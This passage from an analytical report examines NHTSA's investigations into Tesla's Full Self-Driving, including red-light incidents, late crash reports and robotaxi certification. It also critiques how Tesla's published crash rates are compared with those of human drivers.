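FSD can run a red light even when the driver is doing everything Tesla asks. After the car stops at the light, a driver who is watching the road with no foot on the pedals may get no warning before it moves. NHTSA is therefore asking whether an unexpected action by the software can "forestall the driver's supervision", leaving too little time to correct it. When a driver overrides FSD by pressing the accelerator, the driver acts first and can end the override by releasing the pedal, if he realizes he is pressing it.

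If FSD misreads the lights at one intersection, other cars with the same software may make the same mistake, as the reports from Joppa suggest, and Tesla can correct it for all of them. But the car in Katy reached its speed because the driver pressed the accelerator, so the crash is weak evidence of what FSD would do on that street with someone else supervising.

For each crash, NHTSA has asked Tesla for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first traffic violation and includes the driver's steering, braking and accelerator inputs. This should show whether the software or the driver caused the car to run a red light, which a record that FSD was engaged cannot show.

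An override can still be part of a defect case if the design does too little about foreseeable misuse. The Autopilot recall of December 2023 is a precedent, because NHTSA was concerned that Tesla's controls might not prevent drivers from misusing Autosteer. To bring a similar case based on the Katy crash, NHTSA would have to allege that FSD gives drivers too little warning of an override or allows too much power on residential streets. The agency would probably want more than one such crash first, and it has announced no investigation of this kind.

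### Late and missing crash reports

Both defect investigations rely partly on crash reports that Tesla must file under the Standing General Order. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla was required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed, and submitted many of the late reports in a single batch.

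The first version of NHTSA's questions, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (25 September 2025), listed about 120 reports. One of them, number 13781-7181, also appears among the crashes in the visibility investigation, so the delays affected evidence the agency was using. A long gap between a crash and its report does not prove a violation, because Tesla may have learned of the crash late.

In that version, NHTSA also wrote that it had received allegations that Tesla had not passed on crashes reported to it by customers. It demanded a list of every such crash since August 2021. NHTSA dropped that demand when it reissued the letter on 10 October. It instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that Tesla's own data do not support, and why Tesla had not reported one crash that killed four people. Tesla's reply was due on 21 November 2025, and NHTSA has published no outcome.

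The Katy crash falls within this inquiry only if Tesla reported it late. Elluswamy posted about the crash on 22 June, so Tesla knew of it by then and had to report it to NHTSA by about 27 June.

Crash reports have meanwhile increased. Tesla's filings for July 2026 listed 236 crashes involving driver assistance, a monthly record, and four were fatal (Lambert 2026, *Tesla's record month*). Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, covered further deaths in November and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records. Without mileage data, these totals don't show whether FSD is becoming more dangerous.

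In July 2026, NHTSA closed its separate inquiry into phantom braking. On 9 October, it began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in school zones. The petition is based on a handful of incidents, none of which was a crash.

### What Tesla's crash rates measure

Tesla publishes its own crash rates for FSD. The most detailed recent figures, from February 2026, are in *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (Teslarati and Drive Tesla Canada, 2026).

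| Type of driving | Major collisions | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD (Supervised) | 830 | 5.3 million |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 16,131 | 2.2 million |
| Tesla driven manually, without them | 250 | 855,000 |
| All US vehicles, as Tesla estimates | Nearly 5 million | 660,000 |

By November, Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). If the US estimate has not changed, that means one major collision about every 5.9 million miles.

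Tesla counts a collision as major, roughly, if it sets off an air bag or similar restraint. The rate measures how often this happens when a person and the software drive together, so it can't show how safely FSD would drive alone. If FSD makes a dangerous mistake and the driver brakes in time, no crash is counted. The Katy crash presumably does count if the air bags fired, even though the driver commanded the speed.

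Tesla also has to decide which crashes to attribute to FSD. In a 2026 letter to NHTSA, published by Senator Markey's office, senators criticised the company for counting a crash only if FSD was on in the five seconds before it, while the window in the Standing General Order is 30 seconds. If a driver switches FSD off in a dangerous situation and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts that crash as manual driving. The senators also objected that the data Tesla receives from its cars are incomplete.

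### Problems with the comparison to human drivers

Tesla calculates its US average from government data by dividing the miles that all vehicles travel by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Many cars need towing even when no air bag deploys. In a two-car crash, both cars count even if only one had serious damage. Both choices make the average driver look worse next to FSD. Police never hear of some crashes, which makes the average driver look better, but this probably matters less for crashes serious enough to need a tow truck.

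Differences in the mix of roads can also distort the comparison. Motorhead reports that highways accounted for 58% of FSD miles in Tesla's October 2026 report, and highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose that FSD and humans are equally safe, with one major collision per 4 million miles on highways and one per million elsewhere. If humans did 30% of their driving on highways, they would average one collision per 1.29 million miles. FSD, with 58%, would average one per 1.77 million, which is 37% more miles per collision because of the road mix alone.

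Tesla publishes separate highway and non-highway figures, but the government data it uses are not split this way. It therefore estimates the US rate for each type of road from the pattern in manually driven Teslas. It estimates the US rate of minor collisions the same way, so these baselines, which it labels "U.S. average", are based partly on Tesla's own data.

The cars and drivers being compared also differ. The safety researcher Phil Koopman points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that the average US car is more than 12 years old and so lacks many of the safety features of a recent Tesla. He examined the November 2025 version of the figures and concluded that "none of those claims stand up to scrutiny". Tesla owners may also differ from other drivers in age, income and where they live, all of which affect crash rates.

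### The case for and against Tesla's figures

Tesla can best answer these objections by comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas. The vehicles are similar and send their data through the same system, which removes most of the problems with vehicle age and crash definitions. This comparison reduces FSD's advantage from eight times fewer major collisions to about 2.4 times fewer, which would still be a large improvement if FSD caused it.

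Tesla has also tried to account for the mix of roads. Its *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence for European approval, breaks the results down by road type and reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions under Full Self-Driving than in manually driven Teslas with active safety. The North American part covers about 1.9 billion miles in 2025, according to EVwire. This is the strongest evidence in Tesla's favour, because a greater share of highway driving cannot explain an advantage on each type of road.

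Other evidence on the dashboard is much weaker. Tesla reports no collisions due to FSD in more than 793,000 miles of engineering tests in Europe. By Tesla's estimate, even an average US driver would expect only 1.2 major collisions over that distance and have about a 30% chance of none.

The main weakness of comparing Teslas with each other is that drivers choose when to use FSD. They may take over in heavy rain or at a junction where FSD has failed before, so more of the difficult miles are counted as manual driving. A fair test would compare similar trips in similar conditions and include crashes that happen soon after a driver takes over. Outsiders cannot do this because Tesla has not published the necessary data.

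Motorhead argues from NHTSA's records that safety is getting worse because crashes have grown faster than miles driven. From January to September 2026, Tesla reported 950 crashes in which driver assistance was on and an air bag deployed, 414 of them off the highway. That was nearly three times as many as a year earlier. But non-highway driving also rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in a year, which would worsen the overall crash rate even if the software had not changed.

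The crash totals are consistent with Tesla's headline figure. Drive Tesla Canada reported more than 20 million miles a day with FSD in early 2026. At that pace, drivers would cover about 5.5 billion miles in nine months, and 950 air bag crashes would amount to one per 5.7 million miles, close to Tesla's rate. The estimate is rough, partly because some of the 950 crashes involved Autopilot and the total depends on Tesla reporting every crash.

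Supervised FSD may well be safer than the same cars driven manually, but Tesla's comparison with the average US driver exaggerates the benefit.

### How robotaxis raised the stakes

Musk wants Full Self-Driving to work without a driver. In January 2026 he estimated that safe unsupervised driving would require about 10 billion miles of experience, up from an earlier figure of 6 billion, according to Electrek. But those miles come mostly from cars with a human ready to correct mistakes, so reaching the total would not show that the software can drive without one.

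Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. The driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles through September and had 24 reported crashes by Motorhead's count, or about one per 80,000 miles. This rate is not comparable with the one for supervised FSD because companies must report much smaller crashes for driverless cars.

Fortune (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis were four times worse than human drivers. In one of the crashes behind that figure, a robotaxi backed into an object at 1 mph. In another, a bus and a stationary robotaxi collided. Human drivers often don't report such bumps, so comparing robotaxis with their recorded crashes is probably too harsh on Tesla.

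In five robotaxi crashes, a remote operator was driving, yet Tesla reported to NHTSA that the automated system was engaged.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin. NHTSA opened an audit the same day into how Tesla certified that the cars meet federal safety standards, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla told NHTSA that it plans to expand the service gradually.

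The two defect investigations matter more to Tesla than a repair to a driver-assistance feature normally would, because a Cybercab has no human driver to take over. In the visibility investigation, NHTSA is examining whether the software warns a human in time, but a Cybercab has to recognise the danger and stop safely by itself. Its passengers cannot floor the accelerator by mistake, as the driver in Katy may have done, but they also cannot brake if the software runs a red light.
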